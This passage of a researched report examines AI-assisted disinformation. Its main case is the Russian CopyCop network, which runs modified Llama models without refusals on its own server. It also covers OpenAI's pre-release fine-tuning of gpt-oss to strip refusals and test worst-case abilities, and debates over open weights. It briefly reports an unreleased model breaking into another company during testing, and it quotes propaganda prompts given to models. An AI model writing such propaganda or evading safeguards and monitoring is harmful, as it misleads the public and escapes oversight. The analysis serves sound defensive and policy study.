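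Published results may also overstate how well detectors work. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that tests often compare bots with randomly chosen users. It is harder to tell bots from real people who post just as often, and detectors often fail as the bots' personas change.

### Small operations

Small networks leave much less evidence of coordination than large ones. A network of 1,000 accounts contains 499,500 pairs that might look alike, while a network of five contains only ten. Suppose a platform also has 100,000 genuine accounts, which form about 5 billion pairs, and one pair in a million looks alike by chance. A detector that flags similar accounts would then flag about 5,000 pairs of genuine ones. The large network would still be obvious, but the small one would account for only 0.2 per cent of the flagged pairs.

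Searching for groups of similar accounts instead of pairs would help, because five accounts would be very unlikely to all resemble one another if chance matches were scattered at random. But genuine accounts also resemble one another in groups, because fans, activists and news channels discuss the same events at the same time. In the Telegram data, about one forwarded message in ten followed the original within roughly two minutes.

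Some small operations would barely look coordinated. The Zurich team's accounts argued with people on Reddit for months, apparently without arousing suspicion. A detector that analyzes only public posts would miss a few bots in a private chatroom like Ma's.

To make a fringe opinion look like the majority view on a large platform, an operator needs many accounts or posts, which makes the campaign easier to find. Detecting coordination is therefore likely to work better against a faked consensus than against a few patient accounts that argue with people one at a time. In a small community, however, a handful of accounts might be enough to look like a majority.

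Schroeder and colleagues expect a continuing arms race, in which detection is meant to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They also propose stronger identity checks and small subscription fees, which would raise the cost of each fake account whichever model wrote its posts. These measures would put more pressure on a network of thousands of accounts than on an operator with five. Identity checks could also exclude people without documents and endanger dissidents who need anonymity, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified users post without revealing their names.

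## CopyCop, a Russian network that runs its own modified models

Simulations can't show whether real propagandists remove a model's guardrails, or what they gain by it. The best documented real case is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. It generates articles on its own server, very probably with versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that no longer refuse requests. But people, not language models, came up with its most successful stories, and some of the best known spread before the server existed.

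### Who runs CopyCop

John Mark Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who fled to Moscow, very likely operates CopyCop's websites, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company. The company uses CopyCop as another name for Storm-1516, Microsoft's label for the operation. French researchers use the name CopyCop only for the websites that spread Storm-1516's stories.

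Dougan has powerful backers. On 31 December 2024, the United States imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute, and its director, Valery Korovin. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the centre spread disinformation about that year's US election under the direction of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The centre built its own server for its AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked them. The GRU helped pay for the server, the rent on the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites. The Treasury didn't name Dougan or say which models the centre used.

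The evidence linking Dougan to the GRU comes from more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service shared with The Washington Post. The Post's October 2024 article, which the Sun Journal republished, describes payments to his Moscow bank account from a GRU officer using the cover name Yury Khoroshevsky. Dougan replied that someone must have fabricated the documents. He also denied being behind sites such as DC Weekly, one of the network's earliest. Seven months earlier, he had said he owned several similar sites, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024).

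In November 2026, hackers published files from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the files confirm the centre's funding and include proofs of payment for the websites, which Khoroshevsky sent regularly in 2022 and 2023. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that the German newsroom Correctiv compared samples of the files with other data, and that one person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in the files. Two sets of documents now point to the same officer, which makes Dougan's denial hard to believe.

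The network has grown quickly. Recorded Future had linked 12 sites to it by spring 2024. The operators registered 120 more in three days that May, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*. By September 2025 they had set up over 300 that year, including 94 aimed at Germany's federal election and at least 141 that posed as French news outlets. Some of the sites are rudimentary, and several in one cluster still carried the newspaper title from their website template.

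### DC Weekly before and after AI

The network started with a commercial AI model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that, it used a language model to rewrite stories. One of the first rewritten articles included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

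After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the period before it. Wack and colleagues chose that comparison because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that something else at the site, such as its staffing, changed at the same time.

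AI also gave the operators a wider choice of sources, because they didn't need to find articles that already had the right slant. With a language model, DC Weekly could take a story from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and add the slant. Leftover text shows that a model also scored articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which to use.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy

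$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and one split equally between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch. But this shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered more of them. A site could cover all 28 topics and still average 0 if each article kept to one. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range.

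The rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claim, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Respondents also found the website equally credible in both cases.

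The study is good evidence that AI let a propaganda site publish more without making its articles less convincing. But the site used a commercial model, so the study is little evidence of the value of removing guardrails.

### Why the network moved to its own server

OpenAI's models don't seem to have refused many of CopyCop's requests for slanted articles. In more than 90 articles on one CopyCop site, Recorded Future found a leftover instruction, which the models had followed, to attack the French government's policies from a conservative position. In other articles, the models had complied with similar requests and added notes that described the text as favouring Republicans and Russia and being cynical about NATO.

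CopyCop had a bigger problem in spring 2024, when its sites began to have difficulty reaching Western AI systems, according to the documents that the Post reviewed. Dougan asked Korovin for money for a server that could generate the articles without Western services, and the server was running by that summer. Clint Watts, who heads Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, said that producing more in-house made Dougan harder to detect and cut off.

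An ordinary open-weight model would have solved both problems. Removing its refusals would have helped only with requests it rejected, and CopyCop mostly asked for slanted rewrites of existing news, which unmodified models often provide.

Dougan complained about bias at a round table in Moscow in January 2025. He said that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and that Russians needed to train models from their own perspective. Removing a model's refusals wouldn't give it that perspective, because it would still have learned most of what it knows about Ukraine from the same text. This may explain his interest in fine-tuning on Russian news.

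### How strong the evidence is

Accounts of CopyCop often run several claims together, although the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop runs language models on its own server | US Treasury; Russian documents; a chatbot login page on a site linked to Dougan; his own computer code | Strong |
| It uses a version of Llama 3 without refusals | Dougan's remarks; traces in the articles | Fairly good for Llama, weaker for the missing refusals |
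| It uses one of two particular uncensored models | A stated knowledge cutoff; the models' popularity | Weak |
| It has fine-tuned a model on Russian state news | Dougan said that he had asked for the articles | Shows only that he wanted to |

The login page that Recorded Future found in March 2025 shows that someone had set up a way to chat with a model, but it doesn't identify the model. Dougan's code, part of which appeared in a French television interview, is more informative because it called software for running models on one's own computer. Together with the Treasury's statement and the Russian documents, the code leaves little doubt about the server.

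Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama at the Moscow round table. He is not a reliable witness, and he benefits from looking technically skilled in front of Russian officials. But he had no obvious reason to name an American company's model if he was using something else.

Recorded Future's case for two particular uncensored models is much weaker. It starts with an article from February 2025 that included the model's note that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future considers Llama 3.1 the closest match and gives its cutoff as March 2023, but Meta gives that date for the smaller Llama 3 model and December 2023 for Llama 3.1. The two uncensored models Recorded Future names are versions of Llama 3, so it mixes up two generations of the model. Models are also often wrong about their own cutoff.

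Recorded Future guessed these two models because they were the most popular of their kind on download sites. The guess is sensible, but the operators could have used a less popular model or removed the refusals themselves. Recorded Future calls the use of the two models "likely" in the report's summary, but in the detailed discussion it says only that CopyCop is "potentially" using one of them.

Dougan said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to use for fine-tuning. There is no public evidence that TASS supplied them or that he trained a model with them.

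Recorded Future has a commercial interest in the threat, and its recommendations include several of its own products. But Clemson University, Microsoft, NewsGuard, the EU's diplomatic service and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, have broadly confirmed its description of the network. The claim about two particular models rests on Recorded Future's analysis alone.

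### Instructions left in French articles

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the articles. It compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's websites with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from mainstream French newspapers. The list of websites came from VIGINUM and Recorded Future, so the study examines how the network wrote its articles but not who ran the network.

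The researchers used a language model to search for traces of AI generation and found some on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the traces were model-generated comments on the text or the instructions. Another 81, mostly on one site, contained claims to be an expert, often with decades of experience, and 42 contained stray English. Together, these 238 articles make up 9 per cent of the collection. The articles with comments are the clearest evidence, because nobody checked the search against human judgement and some of the English may have come from the website software.

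One article, about Ghislaine Maxwell and Jeffrey Epstein, began with the model's ten-point checklist of its own compliance with its instructions. The instructions were to rewrite a source article in French without mentioning other media. They also required the model to condemn President Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, speak well of Vladimir Putin, and stress France's economic problems if the source mentioned them.

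The model did this badly. Its output included the claim that it had directly condemned Macron, with the words "We firmly oppose" as proof. But the published article doesn't mention Macron, and those words refer to conspiracy theories. The article praises Putin's clear-sighted vision, then ends with a call for "a balanced analysis based on tangible evidence".

The instructions may explain some of the differences between CopyCop's articles and the newspaper articles. On average, 11 per cent of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32 per cent in a newspaper article. This fits an instruction not to mention other media. CopyCop's articles were also more subjective and more negative. Nearly 10 per cent of them shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 per cent of the newspaper articles.

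However, CopyCop's articles differ from the newspaper articles in being propaganda as well as in being AI-written. Human propagandists also tend to quote few sources, so a low rate of quotation doesn't by itself suggest that a machine wrote the text. The comments and the checklist are much better evidence that one did.

### How rewriting a text can hint at its author

Icard and colleagues also tried to work out which models had written the articles. Their method relies on how language models edit text. When someone asks a model to improve a text, it tends to replace wording to which it assigns a low probability with wording it is more likely to generate. It therefore tends to make fewer changes to a text it wrote itself.

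The researchers had seven models rewrite every article in both collections seven times. They measured how much of each text survived with

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(t_1, t_2)}{\max(|t_1|, |t_2|)}$$

where $\text{lev}(t_1, t_2)$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the original $t_1$ into the rewrite $t_2$, and the denominator is the length of the longer text. Turning "a big loss" into "a heavy loss", for example, takes five changes, and the longer phrase has 12 characters. The similarity is 1 − 5/12, or about 0.58.

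| Model that rewrote the articles | Which articles it changed less |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, with its guardrails | CopyCop's |
| Two uncensored versions of Llama 3 | CopyCop's |
| Mistral | CopyCop's (the largest difference) |
| Zephyr, a model based on Mistral | CopyCop's |
| Qwen 2 | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 | The newspapers' |

The results are consistent with Recorded Future's view that CopyCop used Llama 3, but they suggest Mistral at least as strongly. The network may have used models from both families, or the two families may produce similar text. The test also can't show that the operators used a model without refusals, because ordinary Llama 3.1 gave the same result as the uncensored versions.

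The effect was also small. Whether an article came from CopyCop or a newspaper explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in articles' average similarity. The method is therefore of some use for studying thousands of articles together, but of very little use for judging any one of them.

A model might also leave CopyCop's articles unchanged for reasons unrelated to which model wrote them, such as their plainer style. The results for Gemma and Qwen are some evidence against this, since a plain style should have affected them too. The researchers could test the method better by generating propaganda themselves with a range of known models and measuring how often it picked the right family.

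### What the modified models gained and cost the network

Because CopyCop ran its models on its own server, no company could cut off its supply of articles or read its prompts. The network could also add languages cheaply, and in 2025 it began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Most of these benefits come from running an open-weight model, with or without guardrails. None of the articles clearly came from a request that an unmodified model would have refused.

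NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, reported a surge in new output after the server started. It also reported that the network's views rose from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million in October. The second figure is a running total since September 2023, and the first appears to be one too. If so, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month in the eight months before May and about 5.3 million a month in the five months after. That is a modest increase for the run-up to a presidential election, and the server was running for only part of those five months.

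CopyCop's models also made embarrassing mistakes. In June 2025, two of its American sites published an "exclusive" about supposed Russian plans for a huge attack on Ukraine. One version ended with a model-generated note describing the rewrite as clear and concise and its tone as objective. Other articles included model output saying that the input text was unclear, or showed that the model had trouble producing the format the operators' software needed.

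Recorded Future attributes these mistakes to the removal of refusals, which can make a model worse at following instructions. This is plausible, since Halloran measured a large loss in that ability with one removal method, although a gentler method caused almost none. But the models Recorded Future suspects CopyCop uses have only eight billion weights, and models that small make such mistakes even with their refusals intact.

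When CopyCop used OpenAI's models, with their guardrails intact, dozens of its articles also contained leftover instructions. Some kinds of leftover text may have become more common after CopyCop switched to its own models, but no one has counted them in the same way for both periods. The simplest explanation for much of the problem is that the operators published thousands of articles without reading them. A person, or even a simple search for phrases such as "as an AI chatbot", could have caught many of the leaks.

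The mistakes probably drove away few readers, because most of the network's AI-written articles had few to begin with. But investigators learned from them which models the operators had used and what they had asked for.

### Which stories spread

Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses in its threat reports, for the Brookings Institution. It has six categories.

| Category | How far the material spreads |
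|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | Spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading |
| 3 | Spreads to other communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence |

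Recorded Future wrote in 2025 that CopyCop's stories routinely reached Categories 3 and 4 and had in the past reached Category 5. By that measure, CopyCop is more successful than most of the operations in OpenAI's threat reports. The scale only measures spread, though, so a story can reach Category 5 without changing anyone's mind.

The stories that spread were elaborate fabrications. In October 2023, DC Weekly claimed that President Zelensky's wife had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. Its proof was a video of a supposed former employee, who turned out to be a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg. Another story falsely claimed that Zelensky had bought two luxury yachts with American aid. Tens of thousands of people shared the yacht story on social media, and several senior Republicans cited it as a reason to stop the aid.

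According to the AI Incident Database, Dougan later boasted on Russian state television that people had blamed his information for getting Congress to cut off aid to Ukraine. But Congress approved a large new aid package in April 2024. The yacht story clearly reached politicians, which puts it in Category 5, but there is no good evidence that it decided a vote.

Both stories appeared before the network had its own server. Some later successes used AI, but mainly to create fake audio and video. In August 2024 the network spread a faked recording in which Barack Obama seemed to imply that Democrats had ordered the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Researchers think the network was probably also behind a fake video that accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abusing a student. The video got nearly five million views on X in less than 24 hours, about as many as the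 whole network had been getting in a month.

The bulk articles got far less attention. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that social media users and other networks had done little to spread them. A year later it examined 35 of the network's American sites and found that only six had carried one of CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

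A site that publishes an invented story about Zelensky looks more like a real newspaper if it also has hundreds of these articles about sport, crime and local politics. But they don't need to be very good, and any chatbot will rewrite an ordinary news story.

The articles may also be meant for AI models to read. Dougan has said openly that he wants to influence these models, and chatbots that search the web could find the same false story on many CopyCop sites and treat it as well supported. The number of articles could therefore matter even if no person read them. Recorded Future warns of this danger but doesn't measure how often CopyCop's stories appear in chatbots' answers.

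Getting attention for the main stories takes people and money. CopyCop relies on pro-Russian influencers who already have audiences, and on other Russian networks that repeat its claims. Some of this promotion is clumsy. Two influencers promoted the same story about Moldova with identical wording within 20 minutes of each other, and platforms can detect that kind of coordination fairly easily.

### CopyCop in 2026 and other operators

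The network has kept operating despite repeated exposure. The EU sanctioned Dougan and others in 2025, and Germany summoned the Russian ambassador that December over interference in its federal election. All the French sites that Icard and colleagues studied have since shut down. Yet in 2026 the operation tried to influence state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. It also spread false claims about three Democratic candidates for the US Senate, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026).

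The November 2026 hack may do more damage than the earlier exposures. The files include a reconstruction of the program that Dougan wrote to mass-produce articles with AI, which Bernhard calls the heart of the campaign. They also show that he had fallen out with his superiors, and *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) presents them as a record of his rise and fall. If the network depends heavily on his software, losing him could disrupt it more than losing access to a model, because his backers could replace the model with a free download but would need someone else to maintain the system.

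Other operators also run their own models, though there is little evidence that they have removed the guardrails. The Chinese operation that OpenAI discovered through one user's progress reports had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on its own computers. Both are open-weight models, and the operators may have used them without modifying them.

GoLaxy, a Chinese company, is another possible case. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University drew attention to internal documents that describe an AI system for tailoring propaganda to individuals. These documents are weaker evidence than thousands of published articles, because a company may exaggerate what its product can do. Such a system also might not need a model without guardrails, since unmodified models will readily adapt a political message to a particular reader.

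## OpenAI's worst-case tests before the release of gpt-oss

Meta couldn't take Llama 3 back from CopyCop, so its best chance to limit misuse came before release. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, partly because it feared they would produce fake news. In 2025, before deciding to publish the weights of gpt-oss, it tested how dangerous it could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, but not in persuasion or misinformation.

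### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions. It released the other three in May, August and November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, the company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive social media posts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

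In the meantime, outside researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied the risks by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. They showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. GPT-2 had no safety training, so there were no guardrails to remove. Fine-tuning gave each model a consistent ideology, much as it later made GPT-4chan write like the users of a forum.

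Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The version released in May scored 6.07 out of ten, the August version 6.72 and the largest version 6.91. OpenAI said that the small gain over the August version made it more inclined to release the largest one. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the gain since May was more than four times as large. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can release a long series of small improvements without ever assessing the total change.

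OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this doesn't show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2 often wrote incoherently, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models improved. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so by then withholding GPT-2 did little to limit access to such models. OpenAI completed the staged release mainly to give other developers a full example of one.

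A staged release also works only if the weights stay private in the meantime. When Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Testing the model an attacker would use

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company tested the larger model beforehand. They point out that developers of other recent open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those figures apply to the models as released, but a determined attacker would fine-tune them first. So the researchers, who all worked at OpenAI,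 fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves and measured what the altered model could do.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far better equipped than the researchers who removed the guardrails of Llama 2 for less than $200. A state agency could afford such an effort, but CopyCop has shown no sign of attempting one.

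The researchers first used further training to cut the model's refusals to nearly zero, which didn't lower its scores on general tests. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. They compared the biology version with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below "High", the level of ability at which its rules require special safeguards.

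| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests used by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, but often by little or nothing |
| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |
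| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not tested |

In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release.

The researchers didn't fine-tune the Chinese models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead and therefore the danger of releasing it. But they used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a better attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI also wanted to release gpt-oss and ran most of the tests itself. Even so, testing the altered model was clearly better than counting the original's refusals, and other developers could copy the method.

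### When removing refusals makes a difference

On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts. In the hacking tests, by contrast, the released model never refused, so removing refusals could not improve its results, and specialised training improved them only slightly.

Testing misinformation as well could have shown which pattern it follows. Most unmodified models write false stories and slanted posts fairly readily, so misinformation probably resembles hacking more than biology in this respect. But specialised training might help more with persuasion than it did with hacking, since in the British experiments a reward model made a small Llama model much more persuasive.

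OpenAI could have run a similar experiment on gpt-oss at modest cost. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two models at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

participants, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their final ratings. If $\sigma$ is 25 points and $\delta$ is 3, then $n$ is about 1,090. A trial with a little over 2,000 people would be a small expense beside the computing budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. It would measure only persuasion in a paid conversation, so OpenAI would also have to test how well the model could run accounts and attract an audience, for which there is no established method.

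Outside researchers have studied misinformation and guardrail removal separately on other open-weight models. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia measured misinformation from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 with their guardrails in place. TamperBench fine-tuned smaller Qwen models, but scored them on harmful requests in general. A developer could measure misinformation from a model whose guardrails had been removed by fine-tuning, and do so before anyone downloaded the model.

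### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI left persuasion out of the gpt-oss tests because its Preparedness Framework had stopped covering persuasion four months earlier. The framework sets out which abilities the company must measure before releasing a powerful model. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion, and the highest threshold for that ability was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest.

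OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised on 15 April 2025, tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

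OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. It most obviously fails on severity, because a manipulated election needn't kill anyone or cause a measurable economic loss. Influence operations also existed long before 2021, and their effects usually build up slowly. The case that persuasion can't be measured is weaker, since researchers have measured it in large randomised experiments. It is much harder to say what size of effect in an experiment would correspond to serious harm outside it.

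OpenAI now relies on other measures. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, instructs its models not to manipulate political views, and investigates misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and supports technical standards and state laws for showing where content came from.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted critics of the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said the change ignored people for whom persuasion may be especially dangerous, such as children and people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would drop risks from their rules just as models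 came close to posing them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive".

An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical or biological attack, so it seemed reasonable to deal with it through the terms of service.

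This is a fair argument for ChatGPT, where OpenAI can enforce its terms. For example, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, probably run from China, for covert influence work. But the argument doesn't work for gpt-oss, because OpenAI can't enforce its terms on downloaded copies. OpenAI chose to address persuasion through enforcement after release instead of testing before it, so its open-weight models get very little of either.

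Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised another change in the revised framework, which no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. When OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the framework still calls for fine-tuning the model as part of the tests, as Wallace and colleagues did, but those tests cover only the tracked categories.

OpenAI is now changing the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to two cybersecurity events: an unreleased model had broken into another company during testing, and an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the framework and confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. Neither event gives the company a new reason to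 track persuasion.

### Marginal risk

The decision to release gpt-oss depended heavily on marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the assessments incomplete. For disinformation, they examined Musser's 2023 study of how much money language models could save propagandists.

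| Step | What the disinformation study provided |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A clear account of propagandists producing content cheaply |
| Describe the risk without open models | Examples of mass-produced propaganda, but little on its effects |
| Describe existing defences | A mention of efforts by platforms and AI companies, but not how well they work |
| Show that open models add risk | Evidence that writing gets cheaper, but not that the content works or gets past defences |
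| Consider new defences | The cost of avoiding an AI company's monitoring, but not what social media platforms could do |
| State the assumptions | A clear statement |

Kapoor and colleagues argue that distribution probably costs a disinformation campaign much more than writing does. An operator has to maintain accounts and keep platforms from removing them, and a language model that only writes does neither. Rybar and CopyCop both relied on accounts that already had followers, which is consistent with this argument.

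Assessing marginal risk doesn't always support release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models added considerable risk. Users had already made vast numbers of these images, clearly harming the victims. There was no comparable evidence for disinformation. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, adopted the same definition of marginal risk in its report on open weights and warned that precise estimates were hard to produce.

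Total risk can grow even when the marginal risk of each model is low. If every new open-weight model is 3 per cent more capable than the best one before it, no single release looks important, but after 20 releases the best model is about 80 per cent more capable ($1.03^{20} \approx 1.81$). Wallace and colleagues make the same point without the numbers and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

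OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in response to the revised framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

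### Whether agents make distribution cheaper

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in early 2024, when the main worry was that a model would draft text for people to post. An agent can also run the account, which may make the text easier to distribute as well as to write. This is the best objection to their argument about disinformation.

Suppose that writing takes up a share $w$ of a campaign's budget. AI reduces the cost of writing to a fraction $a$ of what it was, and the cost of distribution to a fraction $b$. The same budget then pays for

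$$\frac{1}{wa + (1-w)b}$$

times as much campaigning. If writing is 10 per cent of the budget and becomes free, while distribution costs the same as before, the operator gets only 1.11 times as much. If agents also halve the cost of distribution, the operator gets 2.22 times as much. These figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement is mostly about $b$.

There is some evidence that $b$ can fall. The Zurich team's accounts on Reddit and Kilcher's bots on 4chan both got real people to respond. But both posted in forums that already had an audience, so neither had to build a following. The most successful operation that OpenAI has disrupted was in Latin America, and its success came more from its real employees than from AI.

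Agents would also make open weights more important to an operator. A person who asks ChatGPT for seven tweets may look like any other customer, but agents running a few hundred accounts that argue about the same subject all day would send OpenAI a steady stream of suspicious requests. An operator could avoid sending them by running the agents on an open-weight model. If agents make distribution much cheaper, the main benefit of downloaded weights would be freedom from monitoring, even if a closed model would write every post.

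Better data could settle much of this. Those who think distribution will remain the bottleneck need to show that agent-run accounts cost about as much to create and maintain as human-run ones, and that platforms remove them about as quickly. Those who expect agents to change distribution need evidence from real platforms that agents gain more genuine followers or conversations for the same money. To argue against open weights in particular, they also need to show that a closed service would have stopped the operators. Social media companies hold most of the relevant records and could compare the reach of known operations before and after those operations adopted agents.

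### The case for open weights

Much of the research on removable guardrails depended on open weights. Arditi and colleagues could find and erase the refusal direction only because they had access to the models' weights. Open weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment years later. Nobody can now exactly repeat the GPT-4 experiments of Pelrine and colleagues, because OpenAI has retired the model. Some studies need a model without guardrails, for example to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive.

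Publishing a model also helps defenders. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 partly to help people detect its output, along with a detector that caught about 95 per cent of it. The company considered the detector too inaccurate to rely on alone, and acknowledged that publishing it would also help people evade detection.

A more everyday benefit is privacy, since a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending its records to an AI company. This also lets influence operators hide their prompts, and a developer can't offer that privacy to hospitals and banks without offering it to influence operators too.

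Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies. Kapoor and colleagues object to each developer of a closed model deciding alone what the model may output. This matters particularly in politics, where a rule against manipulation could easily block legitimate persuasion or unpopular opinions. Open models also let people improve performance in languages that the original developer neglected. Few of these people could afford to train a model from scratch, since training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices.

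These benefits have limits. Researchers who have the weights but not the training data can't trace where a model's biases came from, and open models do little to reduce the power of the few companies that make the chips. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their six steps don't weigh benefits against risks, so a developer could complete all of them and still not know whether to release its model.

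The evidence on misinformation so far doesn't by itself justify keeping a model like gpt-oss closed. Operators could already download capable models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that China had embraced open weights. Withholding gpt-oss would have hindered influence operators very little and deprived hospitals and researchers of a useful model. The evidence still justifies testing for misinformation before release, because a developer can't withdraw the weights if a later study finds that agents have made distribution cheap.

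Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) that some measures work better at choke points downstream of the model. For disinformation, the most obvious choke points are the social media platforms where operators need an audience. The websites where people download altered models are another.

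## Hugging Face, the EU AI Act and responsibility for modified models

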